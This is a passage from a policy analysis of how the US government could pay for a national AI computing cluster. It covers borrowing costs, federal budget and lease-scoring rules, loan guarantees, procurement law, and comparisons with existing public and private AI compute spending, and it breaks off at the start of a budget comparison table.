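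The interest bill depends on when the government borrows and for how long. Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026) gives a 12-month range of 3.96% to 5.31%. On a debt of $1.18 trillion, interest at those rates would be about $47 billion to $63 billion a year. Short-term debt is cheaper. The three-month rate was 4.34% in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.06 point over week* (2026), and borrowing at that rate would save about $8 billion a year. But the Treasury would have to keep replacing that debt at whatever rate investors then demanded.

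Even at 5%, the government borrows more cheaply than Oracle, which paid at least 7% on its November bonds. At 7%, interest on the same debt would be $83 billion a year.

The table leaves out the cost of running the cluster and replacing its chips. Electricity for 20 gigawatts would cost about $12 billion a year at Epoch AI's rates. Roughly $135 billion of each year's $200 billion would go to machines that last about five years. The first machines would need replacing in the seventh or eighth year, just as the original money ran out. Congress would then have to provide about another $135 billion a year or let the cluster fall behind.

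### Renting doesn't avoid the large appropriation

Congress could try to avoid such a large sum by having an agency rent a cluster and pay year by year, as OpenAI plans to do in Ohio. But under OMB's *Budgetary Treatment of Lease-Purchases and Leases of Capital Assets* (2025), the agency would usually need most of the money before it signed the lease.

The rules treat a lease as ordinary renting, called an operating lease, only if it passes every test below. Otherwise they treat it much like a purchase.

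| Test for an operating lease | How a cluster might do |
|---|---|
| The owner keeps the asset, and the government has no option to buy it at a bargain price | passes if the contract is written that way |
| The lease lasts no more than 75% of the asset's useful life | a 20-year lease on a 30-year building passes; a five-year lease on five-year chips fails |
| The payments are worth no more than 90% of the asset's market value today | a long lease probably fails |
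| The asset is for general use and not built to the government's own specifications | doubtful if the government wants special security |
| A private market exists for the asset | passes |

A deal like OpenAI's would fail the market value test. SB Energy's leases cost about $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt, excluding chips. At a 5% discount rate, 20 years of those payments are worth about $30 billion today, while Epoch AI's average price for the building, land and utility works is $12 billion. Some of the rent may pay for power equipment, but the lease would still fail if the property were valued at the $25 billion per gigawatt in Nvidia's guarantee, which includes power and transmission.

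An agency that signed the same lease for 8 gigawatts would therefore need about $240 billion of budget authority on the day it signed, even though the Treasury would pay the rent over 20 years. This requirement would show Congress the full commitment while it could still refuse it.

An operating lease doesn't make funding much easier either. The agency needs enough money to cover all the payments it has promised, or the first year's payments plus the cost of canceling. This favors short rentals that are cheap to cancel, but they cost two to four times as much per year as long contracts.

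A cloud computing contract might avoid the lease rules if the supplier rents out the same machines to many customers, because the rules don't treat ordinary service contracts as leases. But if a company has to build a cluster mainly to serve the government, the agency must ask OMB how to count it. Early in planning, agencies must also send OMB any proposed lease of a capital asset that would cost more than $50 million in total, and a cluster would cost many thousands of times that much.

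Congress also can't solve the problem by waiving the Antideficiency Act in the law, because OMB's *Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025) states that such language doesn't change how much the budget has to show. OMB, the Congressional Budget Office and the two budget committees all use these guidelines, and none of them can change them alone. Congress can still vote to exceed its own spending limits, which takes a simple majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate.

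### Loans and guarantees look much cheaper

Since fiscal year 1992, the budget has counted federal loans and guarantees at their estimated lifetime cost to the government instead of the amount lent.

Suppose the government guarantees a $100 billion loan to a company that is building a cluster. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the company will default, in which case selling the site would recover 40% of the loan. The expected loss is 10% of the unrecovered $60 billion, or $6 billion. If the company pays $1 billion in fees, the government's expected cost is $5 billion, with all amounts in present value. Congress therefore appropriates $5 billion to support a loan 20 times that size.

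That estimate is only as accurate as the default forecast it uses. If the true chance of default is 30%, the expected loss is $18 billion and the cost is $17 billion. The law lets the Treasury cover the increase without another vote in Congress. Nobody has lent on this scale against AI chips for long enough to know the true chance of default, and a fall in demand for computing would make many borrowers default at the same time.

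This shortcut works for a company-owned cluster, but not for one that the government ends up owning. If an agency rents the cluster, guarantees the builder's loan and takes ownership at the end, OMB treats the deal as a purchase in which the government carries the risk. The budget then shows the asset's full cost at the start and counts the outlays during construction. OMB also treats building on federal land as a sign that the government carries the risk.

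### What the US-China Commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asked Congress for "broad multiyear contracting authority" and "associated funding" for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that puts defense orders ahead of others. The rating would let the government get chips and transformers before other buyers, but it wouldn't provide the money to buy them.

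Multi-year authority would let an agency sign one contract for several years of purchases, as the Pentagon already does for some weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025), these contracts cover two to five years and usually include a penalty if the government cancels. That gives the supplier more reason to hire workers and expand its factory. The Pentagon can also order several years' worth of key parts up front, and doing the same would help with a cluster that needs hundreds of electrical transformers.

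But the agency still has to ask Congress for the money every year. If Congress refuses, the agency has to renegotiate, suspend or end the contract. The Commission's second phrase, "associated funding", therefore matters more to a supplier, but the Commission gave no amount.

AI chips also fit the existing law poorly. The Pentagon has to show that the design is stable, usually by having already built and tested a few of the items. It also has to use a fixed-price contract and expect either significant savings or a benefit to the defense industry. Estimated savings are often 5 to 10%, but when the Pentagon's cost office checked four aircraft programs, it found savings of 2 to 8%.

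Those savings are tiny compared with the 37% yearly improvement in computing per dollar. An agency that spent the same sum every year for five years, but locked in the first year's chip and price, would get less than half as much computing as one that bought the latest chip each year. A useful contract would fix the yearly budget and let the supplier deliver newer models, but then the design wouldn't be stable.

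Congress could write a looser law, as it did in 1997 for the first four Virginia-class submarines. It let the Navy sign a single contract for all four, even though the Navy hadn't built one yet and couldn't show that the design was stable. This approach, now called block buy contracting, has no standard legal tests to meet and can cover more than five years. However, the contracts are less likely to include cancellation penalties, so suppliers have less protection.

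Broad wording could also raise the law's official cost. OMB explains that if a law authorizes a project without clearly saying that the agency must wait for an appropriation, scorekeepers assume the agency can start making commitments, and they count the estimated amount against the law. A bill that Congress intended as a contracting reform could therefore be scored as costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

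### How Congress paid for the Manhattan Project

The Commission wanted a program like the Manhattan Project, but Congress funded most of that project without knowing what the money was for. From 1942, the War Department took the money from large Army appropriations for wartime construction and supplies, including one called "Expediting Production". A law from 1809 already required agencies to spend money only on the purpose Congress had chosen, but the purposes of these appropriations were broad enough to include an atomic bomb.

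By early 1944, the Manhattan Project needed too much money to stay hidden from everyone in Congress. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed three House leaders in February and a few senators in June. The leaders agreed to get the money approved without a public explanation. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945.

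This worked because the country was at war, members trusted the War Department, and the project was a small part of the military budget. Congress still pays for secret programs inside the defense bill, but $200 billion a year would be almost a quarter of that bill. Hiding the money would achieve little, because the site couldn't stay secret. The Army's broad, flexible funding is a more useful precedent. The Army could move money between competing methods of making bomb fuel before anyone knew which would work, and a cluster program would need similar freedom to switch between chips and suppliers.

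### Stopgaps and shutdowns

Congress rarely finishes the yearly budget on time. *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (Aherne, 2025) finds that Congress has finished every budget since fiscal year 1998 after the year began, most often in December or March. Congress finished the fiscal year 2026 budget in April, after a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security that began on February 14.

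Until the full budget passes, Congress usually relies on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. This hurts growing projects most. If a cluster received $50 billion in its first year and was due to receive $200 billion in its second, a six-month resolution at the old rate would provide $25 billion instead of $100 billion. A project that hasn't started usually gets nothing, because continuing resolutions normally bar new activities.

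Congress can include exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, in a stopgap funding bill. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that the White House wanted extra money for its Golden Dome missile defense program attached to the next stopgap. The current one expires on December 11, and Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another that would last until February or March. Supporters of a national AI project could also request an exception, but they would have to persuade Congress again for each stopgap.

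If Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, the affected agencies shut down most non-essential work. A funding lapse on December 11 would be the third of 2026. Builders with signed contracts and no-year money could generally keep working. The agency's staff are more exposed because Congress usually funds salaries with one-year money. A builder may need those staff to approve a design change or clear a worker for a secure site.

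### Cancellation partway through

No Congress can stop a later one from taking back money that an agency hasn't committed. In 2025, for example, Congress canceled about $11 billion that it had already approved. Under OMB's rules, canceling uncommitted money counts as a saving in the year Congress does it, so a large unused balance is tempting to cancel.

In 1993, Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator it had been funding one year at a time. The Energy Department was building it in a 54-mile ring under Texas, and its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion. By then, about $2 billion had been spent and 14 miles of tunnel dug. Congress provided $640 million to close the project down.

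The collider was worth almost nothing until the whole ring was finished. A cluster built one complete building at a time is safer, because if a later Congress cancels the rest, the government still has working computers to use, rent out or sell. The government could lose much more if it built power plants and network equipment for 20 gigawatts before installing any computers.

A president has less formal power to cancel funding than Congress does. Under a 1974 law, the president can propose a cancellation and hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it, but has to release the money if Congress doesn't agree. In August 2025, President Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money was due to expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court let him keep it frozen. No-year money would protect a cluster from this tactic because it doesn't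 expire.

A president who dislikes a project can also slow it down without canceling it. OMB decides when agencies may use the money Congress has given them, and its rules call for a senior review if a project isn't within 90% of its goals for cost, schedule and performance. Many large construction projects would fail to meet that standard at some point.

### Chips that age during procurement

Even if nobody cancels the project, the normal schedule is too slow for AI chips. Suppose an agency chooses a chip in spring 2027 for its 2029 budget request. The president sends the request to Congress in February 2028, and the fiscal year begins that October. Congress finishes the budget in March 2029. The agency signs a contract that fall, and the chips arrive a year later, three and a half years after the agency chose them. By then, new chips would offer about three times as much computing for the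 same money.

A company can shorten most of those steps. Amazon doesn't need a vote to change its order from one Nvidia generation to the next. Congress could give an agency some of the same freedom by appropriating no-year money for "computing capacity" and letting it choose the chips shortly before delivery. OMB already encourages agencies to buy commercial technology in short, separate phases, which would help. But Congress would be approving hundreds of billions of dollars without knowing which machines the agency would buy or from whom.

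## What governments already pay for, from public supercomputers to help for private builders

Congress has never approved anything close to $200 billion a year for AI computing. Existing federal programs for civilian AI computing cost between $30 million and about $1 billion a year. The government gives more help, though less visibly, to company-owned clusters through land, tax relief, loans and share purchases.

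The table mixes appropriations, budget requests and contract ceilings. A request is only what the president has asked for. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract, and the agency may spend far less.

| Program | Sum | Years | Owner of the computers | Chips or gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | $30 million appropriated | fiscal 2026 | mostly companies, universities and laboratories that lend them | under 1,000 H100-equivalents if it all went on a new cluster |
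| US Energy Department science computing centers and network | $784 million appropriated; $782 million requested | fiscal 2026; fiscal 2027 | US government | about 100,000 older GPUs in the two largest machines |
| US Energy Department AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion requested | fiscal 2027 | shared between laboratories and companies | 100,000 Nvidia chips planned for the largest machine |
| Pentagon cloud contracts | ceiling of $9 billion | 2022 to 2028 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | not published |
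| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | ceiling of $800 million | from July 2025 | the companies and their suppliers | not published |
| US Super Intelligence Force | no known appropriation | from October 2026 | none | none |
| European JUPITER supercomputer | about €500 million, including running costs | about six years | European Union and Germany | about 24,000 chips |
| Seven European gigafactories | about €30 billion, public and private | planned | groups of companies with public partners | about 100,000 chips each |
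| Chinese government AI investment | 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), a bank's estimate | 2025 | state bodies, state companies and private firms | no reliable total |

### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to computers, data and AI models. Partners provide most of the computing. Government Executive (2026) reports that the program began in January 2024 as a pilot with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. NSF is now making it permanent and setting up an operations center to coordinate the partners and run the website where researchers apply.

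Congress appropriated $30 million for it in fiscal year 2026. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, reported the sum when the House passed the bill, and Federal Budget IQ lists the same amount in the final agreement. At Colossus 2's price of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 940 of them, compared with nearly 1.5 million in Colossus 2.

In January 2023, the task force that designed the program recommended a much bigger one, at $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $430 million a year.

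NSF's budget also shows that an authorization does not guarantee funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $18.9 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would provide $8.8 billion, less than half as much, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary gives no separate amount for the research resource.

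### The Energy Department's supercomputers

The Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest scientific computers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Congress appropriated $1.116 billion for the department's scientific computing program for 2026, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026). About $333 million of that pays for research in mathematics and computer science. The other $784 million, less than Amazon spends on new assets in two days, pays to run and upgrade the computing centers and the network that connects them.

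The nuclear weapons laboratories have a separate budget. Their largest machine, El Capitan in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips and cost around $600 million.

The department's main AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the 17 national laboratories' computers, instruments and data so that scientists can use AI across all of them. For fiscal 2027, the department asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had received nothing from Congress in 2026. The office would oversee the mission and pay for several AI supercomputers.

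The administration wanted to transfer the $1.2 billion from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of the bill it approved in April. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on November 12, and Congress hadn't finished the 2027 budget by early December.

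Even if Congress approves the full request, the money would pay for only a small part of the planned machines. The largest, Solstice at Argonne, is due to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each does roughly 2.5 times as much work as an H100, so at Colossus 2's price the machine would cost about $8 billion. The department plans to cover the rest through partnerships, in which companies such as Nvidia, Oracle and AMD contribute money and equipment and share the computing with the laboratories. The department can then announce a much larger machine than it could buy, but it gets only part of the machine's time.

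The department has also announced several smaller sums for Genesis research:

- $320 million of investments in December 2025, according to FedScoop
- more than $293 million for teams working on the department's chosen scientific problems, also reported by FedScoop
- $159 million of second-phase awards in October 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*

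Adding these amounts together could count some money twice, because a later award may spend money from an earlier call for proposals. Most of the money goes to researchers rather than to new clusters.

### Military computing and the Super Intelligence Force

Military AI computing is the hardest part of the US total to measure, because the Pentagon buys it through cloud services, weapons programs and classified budgets. Its main cloud contracts, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, share a ceiling of $9 billion through 2028. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The cloud contracts cover ordinary storage and software as well as AI, and the AI contracts pay mainly for models and engineers, so neither figure is a budget for a government cluster.

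The figures may become harder to find. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and redesigned its website. Experts interviewed for *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) urged the renamed office to publish more, as the old office did.

The similarly named Super Intelligence Force is a separate body that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), it will coordinate the federal government's work on AI, but Trump didn't say what powers it would have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others.

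The task force almost certainly has no money of its own. A president can create one with an announcement, but only Congress can appropriate money for it, and no appropriation is publicly known. Its members can use their own agencies' staff and offices, but they can't easily pool their budgets, because annual spending laws have long barred agencies from jointly funding such groups without Congress's approval. The task force could recommend a national cluster but not order one.

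### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centers for training and running AI models, at a total cost of about €30 billion. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave those figures at a meeting of EU leaders in November 2026, according to Xinhua. The original plan, from February 2025, was for up to five centers at a total of €20 billion, so the planned cost per center is still about €4 billion.

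Most of the money is supposed to come from companies. In July 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure and that host countries at least match it. If both pay 17% of the full €30 billion, the public share is €10.2 billion and companies pay €19.8 billion. If the percentages apply only to computing equipment, which is about 68% of the cost of a typical site, the public share falls to about €7 billion. In return, the public partners would get a share of the computing time.

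In 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries. But submitting one required little commitment, and the companies involved still had to raise their two thirds of the money.

At $1.15 to the euro, the whole plan would cost about $35 billion, enough to buy about 0.9 gigawatts of IT capacity at Epoch AI's average price. The seven gigafactories together would therefore have less capacity than Colossus 2 has now. They would also be spread across several countries, which suits a policy of giving many European firms access to computing but makes them a poor substitute for one large cluster.

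European governments own JUPITER, a supercomputer in the German town of Jülich. The EU and Germany split its cost of about €500 million, which covers the machine and about six years of operation.

### China

The best available estimate of Chinese government spending comes from Bank of America. In June 2025 its analysts expected China's AI capital expenditure to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) that year. They attributed about 400 billion yuan to the government and about $24 billion to the big internet companies.

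If that estimate is right, the Chinese state paid for more than half of the country's AI investment, while companies pay for nearly all AI investment in the United States. But the estimate is more than a year old, and it depends on what counts as government money. For example, a data center built by a state-owned telephone company could count as public or corporate spending. The $56 billion also covers many kinds of AI investment, not just clusters.

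Official figures are firmer, but each covers only one program. China's plan to build data centers in its western provinces, where land and power are cheap, had received more than 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by mid-2024. Officials said this had brought total investment to over 200 billion yuan. In January 2025, the state set up a 60-billion-yuan fund to buy shares in AI companies.

The largest Chinese announcement came in March 2025, when officials said a state-led venture capital fund would attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, an average of 50 billion yuan a year. The total is easy to misread because some of the money would come from private investors and local governments, and the fund also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy.

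Beijing's rules affect how much computing the money buys. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. The same month, the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers using Chinese chips, because the chips needed more power for the same work. Halving the electricity bill for a gigawatt site would save about $295 million a year at Epoch AI's US price, or about 3.5% of the site's full yearly cost. That is too little to make up for a chip that is much slower or more expensive.

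### What public help is worth to a company's cluster

The next table estimates the value of each kind of US help to a company that builds a site with 1 gigawatt of IT capacity. The site costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking.

| Help | Value to the builder | Official figure | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land | mainly an earlier opening, worth $0.8–1.7 billion of revenue a month | none | rent and whatever else the lease requires |
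| Immediate tax write-off | $4.4 billion less tax in the first year, but most of it is due later | $363 billion over ten years, all industries | no direct payment |
| State sales-tax exemption | $1.6 billion for each set of equipment, at a 6% tax rate | $928 million in Virginia in fiscal 2023 | construction, jobs and other local taxes |
| Federal loan for a power plant | about $58 million a year in lower interest | $1 billion for one reactor | repayment with interest, and more electricity |
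| Government share purchase | cash that it never has to repay | $8.9 billion for a stake in Intel | shares that may rise or fall |

### Federal land

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. In July it chose four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The 16 also included the old uranium plant in Ohio, part of which OpenAI's developer is using.

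A company leases the land from the government and pays for the buildings, chips and usually the power supply. Federal sites are attractive because many already have heavy power lines, and because the department has studied their soil and water for decades, which can shorten environmental reviews.

The value lies in the time saved, because the rent saved is trivial next to the price of the chips. Long contracts for a gigawatt pay $10 to $20 billion a year, so opening one month earlier brings in $0.8 to $1.7 billion of revenue. A site that needs a new power plant may gain much less, because it has to wait for turbines and transmission lines wherever it is. The government could ask for more than rent, such as a share of the computing for its laboratories, but it has to put that in the lease before construction starts, because it has little to bargain with afterwards.

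### Faster tax write-offs

A company normally deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profit over six tax years: 20% in the first, 32% in the second and the rest over the next four. A tax law signed in July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the whole cost in the first year. The rule covers servers, networking and much of the power and cooling equipment, but generally not the building.

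With a corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting $26 billion of equipment in the first year reduces that year's federal tax by $5.46 billion. Under the normal schedule, the first-year reduction would be only $1.09 billion, so the company keeps an extra $4.37 billion that year. It pays more tax in later years because it has no deductions left for the equipment. This works like an interest-free loan from the Treasury, worth about $450 million at a 5% discount rate, or 1.7% of the equipment's price.

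Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the rule would cost $363 billion over ten years. That figure covers all industries, including airlines buying planes and farmers buying tractors, and there is no official figure for data centers. The five hyperscalers may spend $285 billion on processors and servers in the United States in 2026. Writing it all off at once would delay roughly $48 billion of tax, and the delay would be worth about $5 billion. The true figures are lower if a company doesn't have enough taxable profit to use the deductions. OpenAI, which expected to lose money until 2030, gets no immediate benefit.

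This help requires no yearly vote and no contract. The company decides what to buy and keeps everything it builds. The public gets only the extra investment the rule causes, since companies would have made some of the investment they receive help for anyway.

### State sales-tax exemptions

At least 36 states exempt data centers from sales tax on some or all of their equipment. A 6% tax on $26 billion of servers and networking would be $1.56 billion. The owner saves that amount again each time it replaces the chips, so with two replacements over 15 years, the exemption is worth about $4.7 billion. For a profitable company, that is more than three times the value of the federal write-off.

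Virginia, which has the most data centers of any state, usually requires a project to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs to qualify for its tax break. The legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that companies had saved $928 million in fiscal 2023, and that the state recovered about 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it gave up. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found in 2025 that Texas had raised its forecast of the cost of its own tax break for one year from $130 million to $1 billion.

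Supporters point out that without the exemption the equipment would go elsewhere and the state would collect no tax on it. The Virginia commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without it. That is a good reason for Virginia to keep its exemption as long as its neighbors have one. The argument is much weaker for the country as a whole, since a data center that moves from Virginia to Ohio adds nothing to the country's computing capacity.

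### Federal loans for power plants

The Energy Department lends to power projects and guarantees loans from private lenders. In November 2025 it announced a $1 billion loan to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor's owner has to repay the loan. The plant will feed the grid, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years to match what its data centers use.

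The department can usually lend up to 80% of a project's cost. New gas plants for the Ohio campus cost about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, so the owner of a similar one-gigawatt plant could borrow about $2.9 billion. If the federal rate were two percentage points below the market rate, the owner would save about $58 million a year in interest. The loan could be worth much more if private lenders would otherwise have refused the project.

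Congress funds only the expected loss on such loans. ML Strategies reports that the administration requested $200 million in fiscal 2027 to cover those losses for small modular and advanced nuclear reactors. That amount supports $4 billion of lending if officials expect to lose 5% of each loan, but only $1.2 billion if they expect to lose 17%.

The administration also wanted to move $3.5 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law to a "Baseload Power" program. The Congressional Research Service says the program was meant to prevent about 9 gigawatts of plant closures and provide another 9 to 13 gigawatts through upgrades and new capacity. That is less than $200 million per gigawatt, enough to keep old plants open or pay for part of an upgrade but not to build many new plants. The House committee left this transfer out too.

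### Government shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Most of the money came from grants that the government had awarded Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act but not yet paid. Intel had expected to receive that money without giving up any shares, so the deal gave taxpayers a possible return on it.

The government paid $20.47 a share, and its return depends on the price when it sells. It took no seat on Intel's board, and this kind of stake doesn't entitle it to any of Intel's chips. Intel doesn't build clusters. If the government bought shares in a company that does, the company could buy chips with the cash and owe no interest, but the public would share the loss if demand for computing fell.

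### The November 2025 dispute over a federal guarantee

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop" that would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply and cover more of the cost with debt. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to bear the losses if OpenAI couldn't repay its loans.

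Friar wrote that night that OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop for its commitments. She said the word "backstop" had confused her point that government and industry both had to help build American industrial capacity. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major AI developers and that others would replace any that failed. He also said he didn't think anyone had really asked for a bailout, and that the administration wanted to make permits and power easier to get.

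Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, but he considered that a different matter. He also thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI computing, as long as they received the profits.

The denials were accurate about guarantees, but OpenAI had asked for other help. In an October 27 letter to the White House, nine days before Friar spoke, it proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and suppliers of grid equipment. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of such equipment.

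The tax credit would have been worth far more than a guarantee. On a $38 billion site, the credit would be worth as much as $13.3 billion, and the company would never have to repay it. In the previous section's example, the government expected a loan guarantee to cost 5% of the amount borrowed, which would be at most $1.9 billion on the same site. If the credit had applied to the $285 to $490 billion of comparable US spending in 2026, it would have cost the Treasury about $100 to $170 billion in a year. OpenAI eventually got its backstop for the Ohio campus from Nvidia.

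## How to test whether a government could match private spending

A claim that the US government could "match" private spending on AI can mean at least four things. The government could spend as much as the industry each year, build the largest single cluster, gather existing private chips into one project, or buy a fixed share of the capacity that builders add each year.

| Meaning of "match" | Money | Time | Law |
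|---|---|---|---|
| Equal the industry's yearly spending | $285–490 billion in 2026; perhaps $390–670 billion in 2027 | at least three years before payments catch up | a large appropriation every year, or advance appropriations |
| Build the largest single cluster | $95–270 billion for the record at the end of 2028; about $600 billion a year later | two to four and a half years for the first gigawatt | one authorization, with enough money at the start to finish |
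| Gather existing private chips | roughly $240–480 billion a year in rent | months, once a law passes | a new law to take over or rent the chips, with fair compensation |
| Buy a fifth of new US capacity | $57–98 billion in 2026; $78–134 billion in 2027 | one to two years from order to first use | yearly appropriations that don't expire quickly |

The first and last rows start from the part of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending that is comparable to a national project. The 2027 figures assume growth of 37%, the rate the four largest companies would need to reach the $1 trillion Fitzgerald expects.

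### Equal yearly spending

For the government to match the companies' spending, Congress would have to appropriate more than that amount, because the government pays out an appropriation over several years. At the pace in the earlier five-year example, builders would receive only $98 billion of a $490 billion appropriation in the first year and the rest over the next two.

If the industry's spending stayed flat, the government's payments would match it in the third year. If the industry's spending grew by 37% a year and Congress raised each appropriation to keep pace, the government would still pay out only about 72% as much as the companies. To close that gap, Congress would have to appropriate each year what it expected the companies to spend the following year.

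The cost also depends on how long the government has to match private spending. Five years at $490 billion a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, or $5.1 trillion if spending grew 37% a year. Even then, the companies would have more computing power because they had already been buying it for years.

### The largest single cluster

As recently as June 2022, the US government owned the most expensive AI supercomputer, Frontier at Oak Ridge, which had a reported cost of $200 million, according to Epoch AI. By June 2025 the most expensive was xAI's Colossus, with over $7 billion of hardware, 35 times as much.

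Records for computing power don't last long. According to Epoch AI, the first Colossus site took the record in September 2024, when it passed a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. Colossus doubled in size the following February, but Amazon's New Carlisle site overtook it in June 2025.

A government therefore has to plan to match the record as it will stand when its own cluster opens. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. If Congress needed a year to provide the money, the government's first gigawatt would open between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031.

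By then Fairwater should have 2.3 gigawatts of IT capacity. A 2.5-gigawatt site would cost $95 billion at Epoch AI's average price. But if the record for a site's power keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 7 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and 16 gigawatts a year later. Sites of those sizes would cost about $270 billion and $600 billion.

Signing the contracts needn't take long. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon obligated an estimated $60 billion of reconciliation money in about two months. At that rate, an agency could commit $95 billion in a little over three months. Building a working cluster would then take years.

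### Pooling the chips that companies already have

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that pooling the country's AI computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had, even if no new power plant opened any sooner. That implies the largest project had 20 to 25% of the total. If its share has since grown to a third, pooling would only triple its computing.

Berg and Ho think pooling alone would probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year. This assumes the national project would put the same fraction of its chips into its biggest run as the leading company does now. Adding Apollo-sized spending would bring the total to about two years.

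Berg and Ho also list several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might start a national project, but it could also cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips. Developers need to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra chips don't remove the wait for the results. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and they weren't predicting that a national project would happen.

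The pooled chips would also remain spread across dozens of sites, so they would form one project but not one cluster. Moving them to a single site would bring back the problem of finding enough power there.

Pooling isn't free either, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites that total 15.7 gigawatts. In September, it estimated that 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI computing. If the longer list covers about half, the world has about 31 gigawatts, and a US share of 75% would be roughly 24 gigawatts. At the long-term contract rate of $10 to $20 billion per gigawatt a year, the government would owe roughly $240 to $480 billion a year in rent.

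That is about as much as matching the industry's yearly spending, but the government would get the computing far sooner. The companies' customers would lose whatever AI services those chips now run.

### A fixed share of new capacity

At Epoch AI's average price, $285 to $490 billion a year buys 7.5 to 13 gigawatts. A fifth of that is 1.5 to 2.6 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2 has now. A government that put one year's purchases at one site could build a cluster larger than any operating today, although private sites would probably pass it soon.

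The law would have to let the budget grow with the industry. If Congress provided a flat $98 billion a year and private spending grew by 37% a year, the government's purchases would fall from 20% of the industry's spending in 2026 to 15% in 2027 and 11% in 2028.

### What the federal budget could carry

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Net interest on the debt was $1.05 trillion, according to Ma's *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (2026). The Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) puts gross domestic product (GDP) at $33.0 trillion a year.

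The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows defense spending of $804 billion in the first ten months of the fiscal year, a pace of about $965 billion a year. *By the Numbers* (2026), a February forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gives a lower figure, $885 billion or 2.8% of GDP, because it counts only money from the yearly appropriations bills.

The table compares these totals with three levels of AI spending: a trillion-dollar cluster paid for over five years, the upper estimate of comparable private spending, and a trillion-dollar cluster paid for in one year.

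| Compared with | Total | $200 billion | $490 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
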